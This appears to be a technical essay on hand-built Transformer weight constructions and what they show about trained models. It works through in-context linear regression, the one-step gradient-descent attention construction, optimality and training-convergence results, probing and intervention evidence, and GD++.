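# Hand-built Transformer weights as hypotheses about trained models

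## What a hand-built Transformer proves and what it only suggests

A Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, is a neural network that turns a sequence of vectors into another of the same length. What it computes depends on its weights, which are matrices of numbers. An optimisation procedure usually sets these weights by adjusting them gradually to reduce the error on training data, but a person can also write them by hand so that the network carries out a chosen algorithm. A set of weights written this way is called a *construction*. Researchers have published constructions for linear regression, counting, bracket matching and other small problems, and many have then looked for the same mechanisms in trained networks.

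### The Transformer layer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a vector to each. This vector is the initial value of the *residual stream*, a running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one layer writes into it until another layer removes it.

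Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

An attention block contains several *heads* that run in parallel. Write $e_j$ for the vector at position $j$. A head multiplies the vectors by three weight matrices to get a query $q_j = W_Q e_j$, a key $k_i = W_K e_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V e_i$. The dot product $k_i \cdot q_j$ is a score for how much position $j$ should draw on position $i$. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides by their total, so that they become positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, and an output matrix $P$ maps the result back into the residual stream. Summed over heads $h$, the whole block is

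$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + \sum_h P_h \sum_i a_{h,ij}\, v_{h,i}, \qquad a_{h,ij} = \frac{\exp(k_{h,i}\cdot q_{h,j})}{\sum_m \exp(k_{h,m}\cdot q_{h,j})}.$$

Language models also divide the scores by the square root of the key dimension, and they block attention to later positions.

*Linear attention* drops the softmax and uses the raw scores:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + \sum_h P_h \sum_i (k_{h,i}\cdot q_{h,j})\, v_{h,i}.$$

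The weights on the values can now be negative and need not add up to one. This differs substantially from the models people use, but theorists accept it because it makes the algebra much easier. For a single head, substituting the definitions gives $P W_V \left(\sum_i e_i e_i^\top\right) W_K^\top W_Q\, e_j$. The four matrices enter only through two products. The *key-query product* $W_K^\top W_Q$ determines how strongly one position attends to another, and the *output-value product* $P W_V$ determines what an attended position contributes. Elhage and colleagues point out that the matrices also enter only through these two products when softmax is used.

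The MLP block computes $e_j \leftarrow e_j + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 e_j + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Most models also rescale the vectors around each block (layer normalisation), but theoretical work often leaves this step out.

### In-context learning and its standard test bed

*In-context learning* means using examples in the prompt to improve predictions, without changing the weights. For example, a language model given a few French words with their English translations, then one more French word, will often supply the translation. In-context learning is difficult to study with text because it is hard to tell whether the model has learned the task from the prompt or only recognised one from its training data.

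Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, replaced the text with linear regression, and most later theory has done the same. For each prompt they drew a random 20-dimensional vector $w$ and random inputs $x_i$, and set $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. The prompt is $(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{query}})$ and the right answer is $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. Since $w$ changes with every prompt, the network has to infer $w$ from the pairs.

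They trained a 12-layer Transformer with 9.5 million parameters on such prompts. Its normalised squared error fell to 0.02 with 20 examples in the prompt and to 0.0006 with 40. Ordinary least squares, the best possible method here, reaches zero error with 20. Memorisation cannot explain the network's accuracy, because using the best of the 32 million different vectors $w$ from training for a new prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2.

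Theoretical papers often simplify the prompt further by joining each input and its label into a single token $(x_i, y_i)$, with the query as $(x_{\text{query}}, 0)$. The network therefore doesn't have to match labels to inputs, which it would have to do with real text.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The *existence claim* is that some weights make the architecture run the algorithm. A construction proves this by giving such weights. The proof applies only to the architecture it assumes, so a construction for linear attention with joined tokens does not directly prove anything about softmax attention on text.

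The *training claim* is that gradient-based training finds such weights, or weights that do the same thing. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, shows that the existence claim can hold where the training claim fails. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) describes several parity programs written for ALTA, a compiler that turns programs into Transformer weights, so weights for parity exist, at least for some network sizes. But in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026), small four-layer Transformers trained on parity failed to fit even their training data. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) gives a proof that parity is unlearnable for long enough inputs, based on the kinds of function that randomly initialised Transformers compute.

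Parity may be an unusually bad case. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what Transformers can do across 19 tasks, and concluded that "easy" verdicts are less reliable than "hard" ones, partly because "easy" verdicts tend to rest on handcrafted constructions that training may never find. But their results look more favorable to constructions than that conclusion suggests. One of the seven theories, C-RASP, is a small programming language based on counting whose programs compile directly into Transformer weights. It marks seven of the tasks as easy, and the small Transformers learned six of them, at least on inputs of the lengths they had trained on. The two most permissive theories mark 17 tasks as easy, and the Transformers learned only eight of those. One of these two theories only sets an upper limit on what a Transformer can compute, and the other allows unlimited computation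 at each position. A construction that uses modest resources seems to be a fair guide to what a small network will learn when trained on exactly that task.

The *language-model claim* is that a model trained on ordinary text uses the algorithm. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the literature moves from the other claims to this one without justification. Researchers usually train and test a network on regression prompts, whereas a language model learns to predict the next word and picks up in-context learning in the process.

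Small Transformers and pretrained language models do behave differently. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, small Transformers learned to tell whether ones outnumber zeros in strings of up to 32 bits, and still worked on strings up to eight times that length. None of five pretrained language models solved the same task at 128 bits with step-by-step reasoning switched off. However, a language model could check whether a graph contains a given edge, which the small Transformers failed to do.

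### How a construction becomes a hypothesis

A construction for the majority task gives a specific mechanism as well as an existence proof. In the C-RASP version, one head has $W_Q = W_K = 0$, so every attention score is zero and softmax gives every position the same weight. If the value matrix extracts the bit at each position, the head outputs the fraction of ones. An MLP then compares that fraction with one half.

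A *role* is the job that a construction gives to a head or an MLP layer. Here the head averages and the MLP applies a threshold. These roles yield predictions about a trained network, though the existence proof doesn't guarantee them. Some head should spread its attention evenly whatever the string contains, its output should rise with the fraction of ones, and changing that output should change the answer.

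We can easily build another network that attends unevenly but gives the same output as the C-RASP version on every string. Its head gives a score of $c > 0$ to every one and 0 to every zero. With $n_1$ ones and $n_0$ zeros, the ones then receive a total weight of $n_1 e^c/(n_1 e^c + n_0)$. The outputs match if the MLP's threshold moves from $1/2$ to $e^c/(e^c + 1)$.

The roles are more elaborate for regression. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) constructs a single linear attention layer that performs one step of gradient descent. Its key-query product compares inputs, and its output-value product carries the errors on the labels.

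Trying to build weights by hand can be informative even when it goes badly. Saldyt and Kambhampati worked with graph attention networks, which are related to Transformers but restrict attention to the edges of a graph. They wanted to compile the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths by adding up edge lengths, but found that the standard network had no natural place to store the running totals. Trained networks solved the task anyway, so they must do the additions somewhere the textbook algorithm would not suggest, possibly in the final decoding layers.

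### What each kind of evidence can miss

Saldyt and Kambhampati distinguish *effectiveness* (whether a trained network gets the right answers) from *faithfulness* (whether its internal steps resemble those of the algorithm). Much of the difficulty in this field comes from trying to infer faithfulness from measurements of effectiveness.

**Equal outputs on familiar inputs.** The simplest test compares a trained network with an algorithm on the sort of input the network saw in training. Garg and colleagues compared a network with least squares, nearest neighbours and a simple averaging estimator, and only least squares came close to matching it. This rules out the two cruder methods but can't single out one algorithm, because every correct method gives the same answer once a prompt holds 20 independent pairs without noise. Shorter prompts are more informative because they only partly determine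 $w$, and methods can differ in how they choose the rest. On these prompts, the network used only the part of $w$ that the examples determine, as minimum-norm least squares does. But gradient descent from a zero start reaches the same solution if it runs for long enough.

**Equal outputs on shifted inputs.** Changing the inputs can distinguish rival algorithms. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on inputs between −1 and 1, then tested it on a wider range. A gradient step with a learning rate tuned to the old range does badly on the new one, and the trained layer's error rose along with it. Shared failures like this are better evidence than shared successes, because good algorithms all succeed in much the same way. But the test can only distinguish algorithms whose outputs differ on the shifted inputs, so it would never separate the two majority networks above.

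When a construction is small enough, researchers can compare its weights with the trained ones. For one layer, von Oswald and colleagues found that the products of the trained weight matrices matched the construction's after a single scaling correction, and that averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss. This is about as close as anyone can get to showing that two networks share a mechanism. A failed match is much weaker evidence that the mechanisms differ. With five separate layers, the trained network's predictions agreed closely with an extended form of gradient descent, but the simple correction was no longer enough for averaging the weights, and whether a better one exists remained an open question.

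A *probe* is a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations. In the linear case it has the form $\hat y = g(W h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector and the researcher fits $W$ and $b$. If a construction stores an intermediate result at some layer, researchers can use a probe to check whether a trained network holds that result in the same place. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limitations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that later layers may never use it. This is a real concern in Transformers because information from earlier layers stays in the residual stream by default. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports probes that recovered a property well above chance even when the property was random noise irrelevant to the network's task.

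A powerful probe may also compute the quantity itself. The usual remedy is a control task, which trains the same probe on randomised labels, and *Excess Separability* (2026) sums up the consensus that probe accuracy is informative only relative to such a control. A linear probe's failure is weak evidence too that the quantity is absent, because the network may encode it nonlinearly.

A **causal intervention** changes, replaces or removes an internal activation and measures the effect on the output. This tests whether the network uses the information in that activation, rather than only whether the information is there. For example, a researcher can take the head's output on a string that is mostly zeros and insert it while the network processes a string that is mostly ones. The answer flips in both majority networks, which shows that both depend on the head but doesn't tell them apart. To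 do that, the researcher has to force the attention weights to be equal. The C-RASP network's answers stay the same, while the other network starts to reject strings with a slim majority of ones. An intervention therefore tests the head's role only as precisely as the researcher has specified it. Removing a head can also push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and other heads may make up for the loss.

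Some proofs concern the *optimum*, the weights with the lowest possible training loss. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) prove in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that for one linear attention layer and standard Gaussian inputs, the best weights carry out one gradient step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* for Gaussian inputs whose spread differs by direction. The best single layer then adds *preconditioning*, multiplying the gradient by a matrix so that descent progresses evenly in all directions. For deeper networks, most of their results describe only critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, and these may not be optimal. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) objects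 that none of this proves that training reaches those points.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) analyse training itself in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. They show that gradient flow, an idealised training process with infinitely small steps, reaches the global optimum from a suitable random start. The theorem covers only one layer of linear attention. This limit matters in practice because that layer breaks down when the input distribution shifts, while the large softmax Transformers in the paper's experiments performed better.

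### Comparing weights up to equivalence

*Equivalent weights* are different weight settings that compute exactly the same function. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives an example that takes two lines. Pick any $c > 0$. Multiply the queries by $c$ and divide the keys by $c$, then do likewise with the values and the output matrix:

$$(c\,W_Q e_j)\cdot(c^{-1} W_K e_i) = (W_Q e_j)\cdot(W_K e_i)$$

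$$(c^{-1}P)(c\,W_V) = P\,W_V$$

With $c = 100$, the four matrices are very different from the originals, but the head computes exactly the same function. The gradients also change, so ranking heads by gradient size can give a different order even though the function is the same.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how any invertible matrix can take the place of $c$ and how heads can swap places. The hidden units of an MLP can swap places too. Comparing the key-query and output-value products instead of the individual matrices removes the ambiguity inside each head. Linear attention has another ambiguity because, without softmax, a factor can move from one product to the other. The scaling correction by von Oswald and colleagues had to undo this, and Ahn and colleagues state their one-layer optimum "up to re-scaling" for the same reason.

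Equivalent models can also divide one head's role among several heads. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how a head can be split into two with the same key-query product, one contributing a share $\alpha$ of the output and the other $1 - \alpha$. Finding two half-strength averaging heads where a construction has one therefore does not refute the construction.

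This problem affects one of Shen and colleagues' arguments against hand-built weights. At the size of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, the key and query matrices in the gradient-step construction would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, whereas LLaMA's real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged (layer normalisation aside), and a typical rotation fills the top half of the construction's key and query matrices with non-zero numbers. Rotating the queries and keys together fills the bottom half as well, without changing the construction's scores. So counting zeros cannot show whether a trained model uses the construction. Comparing the rank of the key-query product would be fairer, because no rotation changes it.

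## One gradient step in one linear attention layer

In Proposition 1, von Oswald and colleagues give weights that make a single head of linear attention perform one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. The construction consists of four small matrices, so it is easy to check by hand and to compare in full with a trained layer of the same size. People still disagree about whether a single step should be called gradient descent.

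### Changing the labels instead of the weights

Take $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a linear model that predicts $W x_i$ for the input $x_i$. This $W$ belongs to the small regression model, while the Transformer's own weights stay fixed as it processes the prompt. The squared loss and its gradient are

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert W x_i - y_i\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla L(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (W x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

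A gradient step from initial weights $W_0$ with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes them by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (W_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

The attention layer has nowhere to store the new weights, because each token only has room for an input and a label. The construction gets round this by rearranging the error after the step:

$$(W_0 + \Delta W)x_i - y_i = W_0 x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i).$$

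Updating the model has the same effect on the errors as keeping the old model and subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from every label. Attention can do the subtraction, since it adds a vector to every token.

The query has no label, so its label slot starts at $-W_0 x_{\text{query}}$. After the same subtraction, the slot holds $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x_{\text{query}}$, the negative of the updated model's prediction. A final multiplication by $-1$ gives the prediction. If $W_0 = 0$, the slot starts at zero, as in the standard prompt format.

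*CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) calls this "transformed target" view unnatural to work with. *Gradient descent in activation space: a tale of two papers*, a mostly critical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that updating the data is more natural for transformers than updating a separate set of weights, because they work by repeatedly updating the vectors at each token.

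### The four matrices

With the input in the top part of each token and the label in the bottom part, the construction is

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I.$$

The keys and queries keep the input and discard the label, so the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i \cdot x_j$. The value at position $i$ is $W_0 x_i - y_i$, the starting model's error on that example, placed in the label slot. The projection $P$ multiplies the total by the learning rate over $N$. Altogether, the layer leaves every input as it was and changes the label at position $j$ to

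$$y_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (x_i\cdot x_j)\,(W_0x_i - y_i) = y_j - \Delta W x_j.$$

The sum leaves out the query token. With $W_0 = 0$, leaving it out makes no difference, because the query's label slot is zero and so is its value. For other starting weights, including the query would add a spurious error term to its own answer.

These roles give specific predictions about a trained layer. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, its key-query product should be a multiple of the identity on the input part and zero elsewhere. With $W_0 = 0$, its output-value product should read only the label and write to the label slot.

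### A worked example

Suppose the prompt contains the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and the query 3. Both examples fit $y = 2x$, so the right answer is 6. Let the initial weight be 0 and the learning rate 0.4, so $\eta/N = 0.2$.

The values are the negated labels, $-2$ and $-4$. At the first example, the scores are $1 \cdot 1 = 1$ and $2 \cdot 1 = 2$, so the head adds $0.2 \times (-2 \times 1 - 4 \times 2) = -2$ and the label goes from 2 to 0. At the second example, the scores are twice as large, so the head adds $-4$ and the label goes from 4 to 0. At the query, the scores are 3 and 6, so the head adds $0.2 \times (-2 \times 3 - 4 \times 6) = -6$, and flipping the sign gives 6.

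One step solves this problem exactly only because the learning rate is 0.4. For a single weight, the ideal learning rate is the inverse of the average of $x^2$, which is 2.5 over these two examples. If we double the inputs but keep the rule $y = 2x$, the examples become $(2, 4)$ and $(4, 8)$, and the same layer takes a step four times as large. It estimates a weight of 8 and predicts 24 for the query 3. The learning rate is built into the weights, so the layer cannot adapt it to the prompt.

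### Comparing trained layers with the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention layers on regression tasks with 10 inputs. They used 10,000 validation tasks and five random seeds to compare the trained layers with one gradient step from zero, whose learning rate they had tuned for the same tasks.

They first measured the distance between the two predictions, which fell to almost zero. They then compared *sensitivities*, the derivatives of each prediction with respect to the query. Both predictions are linear in the query, so each derivative is the weight vector inferred from the prompt. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was essentially 1, so they point in the same direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, so only the distance between predictions would reveal a step of the wrong size.

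*Gradient descent in activation space* objects that two models can make the same predictions without running the same algorithm. This is true in general, including in the worked example. With one-dimensional inputs, a head could use the labels as keys and the inputs as values. It would then compute $(y_i x_{\text{query}})\,x_i$ instead of $(x_i x_{\text{query}})\,y_i$, which gives the same output.

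But that swap is impossible with two or more input dimensions. The head has to produce $\sum_i y_i x_{i,k}$ for every coordinate $k$ of the query. It gets each term by multiplying a quantity from the key by one from the value, and only the key's quantity can vary with $k$. The only factor shared by $y_i x_{i,1}$ and $y_i x_{i,2}$ is $y_i$, so the value has to carry the label. Behaviour is therefore unusually good evidence of mechanism in this architecture, because a single linear head that matches the gradient step on every prompt must also match the construction's two products, up to scale, in every entry that affects the answer.

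The averaging test, in which a mix of the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either, supports this conclusion. The test depended on the scaling correction. If the trained key-query product were four times the construction's and the trained output-value product were a quarter of the construction's, both layers would take the same step. But a plain average of their products would be 2.5 and 0.625 times the construction's, and the resulting step would be 56 per cent too large.

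The match on shifted inputs adds limited evidence, because the outputs of the trained layer and the gradient step are both polynomials in the numbers in the prompt, and two polynomials that agree throughout the training range agree everywhere. The test mainly confirms that the small differences left after training stay small on the shifted inputs.

Applying the trained layer repeatedly is a more demanding test. If the learning rate in the worked example is changed to 0.2, the first pass reduces the labels from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2 and gives a prediction of 3. The second pass computes its errors from the reduced labels, so it adds only half as much, and the prediction becomes 4.5. The third gives 5.25, and the predictions approach 6, as they would under gradient descent. If the context labels had stayed at 2 and 4, every pass would have added another 3 and the predictions would have exceeded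 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained layer's loss over repeated passes followed the same curve as gradient descent. Training on a single pass does not guarantee this match. Zhang and colleagues point out that in one pass, only the last row of the output-value product and the columns of the key-query product that act on the input can affect the query's answer. The other entries can change the context tokens, but this affects the answer only if the layer runs again.

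### The best weights for a single layer

Ahn and colleagues asked which weights minimise the expected loss when the inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, so that some directions vary more than others. Let $U$ contain the principal directions of the inputs and $\lambda_i$ be the variance along direction $i$. For each prompt, they draw the true weight vector $w$ from a standard Gaussian. Theorem 1 in their paper identifies an optimal layer, which predicts

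$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top A\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i\right), \qquad A = U\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}\right)U^\top.$$

The bracket contains the plain gradient step from zero. The matrix $A$ is the preconditioner, and it replaces the identity used in the key-query product of the original construction.

If we assume the layer has this general form, a short calculation gives the formula. Write $\hat\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ for the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. Since $y_i = w\cdot x_i$, the bracket equals $\hat\Sigma w$, and the layer behaves as if the weight vector were $A\hat\Sigma w$. We want this vector to be close to $w$ on average, and minimising the expected squared error over $A$ gives the condition $A\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\Sigma^2] = \Sigma$. For Gaussian inputs, $\mathbb{E}[\hat\Sigma^2] = \frac{n+1}{n}\Sigma^2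 + \frac1n \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,\Sigma$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. Solving for $A$ gives the theorem's matrix. The harder part of the proof is showing that no other arrangement of the weights does better.

The rotation $U$ lets the layer treat the principal directions separately. Directions with large variance contribute more to the gradient, and dividing by $\lambda_i$ compensates for this. If $n$ is very large, only the rotation and this division remain, and $A$ becomes the inverse of the covariance.

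The other terms appear because a finite prompt gives only a noisy estimate of that covariance. The factor $(n+1)/n$ is a small correction. The term $\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k$ adds the same amount to every denominator, and Ahn and colleagues interpret it as a regulariser that matters more when examples are few or the variance is high. With 20 examples and two directions of variance 9 and 1, the denominators are $9.45 + 0.5 = 9.95$ and $1.05 + 0.5 = 1.55$. The layer's scaling is therefore about 10 per cent smaller than the exact inverse of the covariance would give in the high-variance direction, and about 35 per cent smaller in the low-variance one.

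If all the variances equal 1, the preconditioner is a single number, $n/(n+d+1)$ for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. With 20 examples in 5 dimensions, this is $20/26$, or about 0.77, so the best layer takes a somewhat smaller step than it would with unlimited examples.

Even this optimal step is not very accurate. Its expected error is a fraction $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the error from always predicting zero, which is 23 per cent in this example. Least squares would make no error. For the 20-dimensional tasks of Garg and colleagues, the same formula gives a normalised error of 0.51 with 20 examples and 0.34 with 40. These errors are many times those of their 12-layer network, which therefore does much more than one gradient step.

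Mahankali and colleagues prove a stronger statement for inputs with equal variances: every optimal layer performs one gradient step, so there is no equally good layer that does something else. Their result also allows noise in the labels. The optimal prediction is $\eta\sum_i y_i\,x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}}$ with

$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat w^\top X^\top y]}{\mathbb{E}[y^\top X X^\top y]},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ is the vector of labels and $\hat w$ is the solution to ridge regression, the best possible estimator for this problem. The gradient step from zero points in the direction $X^\top y$, and this $\eta$ is the multiple of it that comes closest on average to the ridge solution. Working out the expectations for noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives $\eta = 1/(n+d+1+\sigma^2)$. Without noise, this is the same step size as in the result by Ahn and colleagues, apart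 from the factor $n$ that turns a sum into an average.

A single linear head cannot perform ridge regression, which requires inverting the matrix $X^\top X + \sigma^2 I$. The head's prediction uses the context inputs only through products of at most two of them, and the inverse is a far more complicated function of those inputs.

Mahankali and colleagues also treat inputs with unequal variances, but they assume that $w$ has covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. Under this assumption, rescaling the inputs reduces the problem to the equal-variance case, and the best preconditioner is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$. So the extra shrinkage of weak directions in Ahn and colleagues' theorem depends on their assumption about $w$ as well as on the inputs.

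### Whether training reaches the optimum

In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, gradient flow arrives at the same preconditioner as in Theorem 1, provided that the initial weights are small enough and have a particular form. In their notation, the two products start at

$$W^{PV}(0) = \sigma\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{KQ}(0) = \sigma\begin{pmatrix}\Theta\Theta^\top & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

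where $\sigma$ sets the scale (it has nothing to do with the label noise above) and $\Theta\Theta^\top$ can come from a random matrix.

At this starting point, the two products already have the roles they have in the construction. The output-value product reads only the label and writes only to the label slot, while the key-query product compares only inputs. Training still has to turn the random block into the right preconditioner and find the right step size. Zhang and colleagues chose this form because it keeps the two products in balance during training, which makes the proof possible, and they leave other starting points to future work. Evidence that training can also find the roles has to come from experiments, such as those by von Oswald and colleagues.

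*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends the convergence argument to softmax attention with very long prompts, using the same initialization scheme.

In the convergence result, the trained layer's preconditioner depends on the prompt length $N$ used in training and stays fixed when the layer later receives a prompt of length $M$. Ignoring the dimension and the covariance, the excess error is of order $1/M + 1/N^2$, so giving the trained layer more examples reduces only the first term. In the example with 20 training examples and 5 equal-variance dimensions, the layer would still scale its estimate by $1/1.3$ if the test prompt were infinitely long. Its error would then be about 5 per cent of the error from always predicting zero.

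The same formula explains which changes to the prompt the layer can handle. For long prompts, the layer approximates the best linear predictor even when the labels are noisy or come from a nonlinear function. The query can also come from a different distribution than the examples. But if the examples' covariance differs from the one in training, the fixed preconditioner no longer cancels it, as in the worked example with doubled inputs. Training a single linear layer on prompts with many different covariances does not solve this, because one fixed matrix cannot be the inverse of them all.

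### Whether one step counts as gradient descent

The simplest objection to calling this gradient descent is that a step from zero involves hardly any of what people associate with the term. When $W_0 = 0$, the starting model predicts zero for every input, so its errors are the labels with the sign reversed. The layer averages the products $y_i x_i$ and takes the dot product of that average with the query. A statistician would call the average an estimate of the covariance between inputs and labels (their correlation, up to scaling), and could explain the layer without mentioning a loss function.

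*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that both descriptions are correct. For the loss $\frac12\mathbb{E}\lVert w - Bu\rVert^2$, where $u$ is the input and $w$ is now the target, the gradient with respect to $B$ at $B = 0$ is minus the covariance between target and input. Reading out the covariance is therefore the same computation as taking one gradient step from zero, and no experiment on a single pass can distinguish them.

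The best reply to the objection is that the construction also changes the context labels, which estimating a covariance would not require. It replaces each label with the error that remains after the step, which is exactly what a second step needs. Ahn and colleagues prove that a stack of $L$ layers of this form performs $L$ successive steps of preconditioned gradient descent, a result that the covariance description alone would not lead anyone to expect. The repeated-application test also supports the reply, because applying the trained layer repeatedly works only if it updates the context labels correctly.

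However, the label update distinguishes gradient descent from a covariance estimate, and a network with just one layer never uses the updated labels. The evidence for the construction is cleanest in one-layer networks, but there "one gradient step" is accurate without being more informative than "covariance estimate." The name adds information only for deeper networks, where the evidence is more complicated.

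The clean match between a single trained layer and one gradient step also relies on the tasks being centred on zero. If the true weight vectors average to some $m \neq 0$ across tasks, a sensible learner would start from $m$, but the standard prompt sets the query's label slot to zero, which amounts to an initial guess of zero. Xie, Yuan and colleagues report in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* that the usual equivalence between linear attention and a gradient step does not hold in this case. Extra heads do not remove the remaining error, which depends on the initial guess for the query. Hand-built constructions need not start from zero, and *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) gives a multi-layer one for arbitrary initial weights.

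Commenters have also disagreed about whether to call such a layer an optimizer. In *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum thread on the paper by von Oswald and colleagues, davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself performs optimization. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that calling the layer an optimizer was "vacuous". The layer computes one fixed function, which happens to be the gradient step for squared loss, and has no general procedure for taking gradients. Any program could count as an optimizer if we could choose the objective afterwards.

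The mathematics of the layer supports nostalgebraist's point. For the layer to minimise absolute error instead of squared error, the value would have to carry only the sign of each error. No choice of the four matrices makes a linear head compute a sign, so changing the weights could not switch this layer to the new objective. A participant in the same discussion asked where the line would be if a network could switch between three objectives, and suspected that there might not be a sharp one. That seems right, but a single linear head has only one objective, so it is not a borderline case. It also lacks both features required by a common definition of an optimizer, which the participants quoted: a search through possible outputs or plans, and an explicit representation of the objective.

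*Gradient descent in activation space* objects instead that linearity makes the single-layer result almost inevitable. The essay slightly overstates this by treating the layer as one matrix multiplication. The prediction is linear in the query, but it also depends on products of inputs and labels, so doubling every number in the prompt multiplies the prediction by eight. The broader point still holds up well. Mahankali and colleagues show that the best layer still performs a gradient step for *linear* regression when the training labels come from a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network of any depth. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from exploiting more complicated structure in the labels. If the layer ends up with the same algorithm whether or not it suits the task, its success on linear regression is better evidence of how little a linear head can compute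 than of a general tendency of Transformers to learn gradient descent.

Von Oswald joined the forum discussion and limited the claim to the simple problems the paper studies. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) rederives the construction and warns more strongly against using it to explain in-context learning in practical Transformers, which violate its assumptions.

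## Several attention layers and faster regression algorithms

Because the constructed layer leaves the remaining error in every label slot, a stack of $L$ copies takes $L$ gradient steps. If trained networks work the same way, one with $L$ linear attention layers should perform like $L$ steps of gradient descent. Trained networks do better, and researchers disagree about which faster algorithm explains the difference.

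### One gradient step per layer

In Lemma 1, Ahn and colleagues state the prediction for layers that each have their own preconditioner $A_\ell$. They prove that after $\ell$ layers the query's label slot holds $-w_\ell\cdot x_{\text{query}}$, where $w_0 = 0$, $R$ is the squared loss on the examples and

$$w_{\ell+1} = w_\ell - A_\ell \nabla R(w_\ell).$$

This applies to every layer as well as the final output. Reading the slot partway through the stack should give the answer gradient descent would have reached by that point.

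How fast gradient descent converges depends on the inputs. Let $S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. Its eigenvalues measure how widely the prompt's inputs spread along each principal direction, and its *condition number* is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. A plain step of size $c$ multiplies the error along a direction with eigenvalue $s$ by $1 - cs$. If the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, the best fixed step size is 0.8, and each step leaves 60 per cent of the error in both directions. A larger step would overshoot further in the first direction, and a smaller one would leave more error in the second. If the two eigenvalues were equal, a single step could remove all the error.

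Von Oswald and colleagues first tested the prediction on a *looped* network, which applies one linear attention layer twice with the same weights. Early in training, its outputs resembled those of two steps of gradient descent with a tuned learning rate. But the network kept improving until it outperformed those two steps, and the resemblance weakened. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't fully describe even a two-layer network.

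### How GD++ improves the inputs

Von Oswald and colleagues traced the difference to the inputs, which the one-step construction leaves alone. *GD++* is gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step to make the regression problem better conditioned. It needs only one change to the construction. With $W_0 = 0$, the output-value product becomes

$$P W_V = \begin{pmatrix} -\gamma I & 0\\ 0 & -\eta/N\end{pmatrix},$$

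where the top-left block used to be zero. The score between two positions is still $x_i \cdot x_j$, but position $i$ now contributes $-\gamma x_i$ to the input slot as well as a correction to the label slot. Every input, including the query, changes according to

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\,x_j.$$

An eigenvalue $s$ of $S$ then becomes $s(1-\gamma s)^2$, which shrinks large eigenvalues proportionally more than small ones. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the eigenvalue 2 becomes $2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.72$ and the eigenvalue 0.5 becomes $0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 0.405$. The condition number falls from 4 to about 1.8. If the step size is adjusted to the new eigenvalues, the next gradient step leaves 28 per cent of the error instead of 60 per cent.

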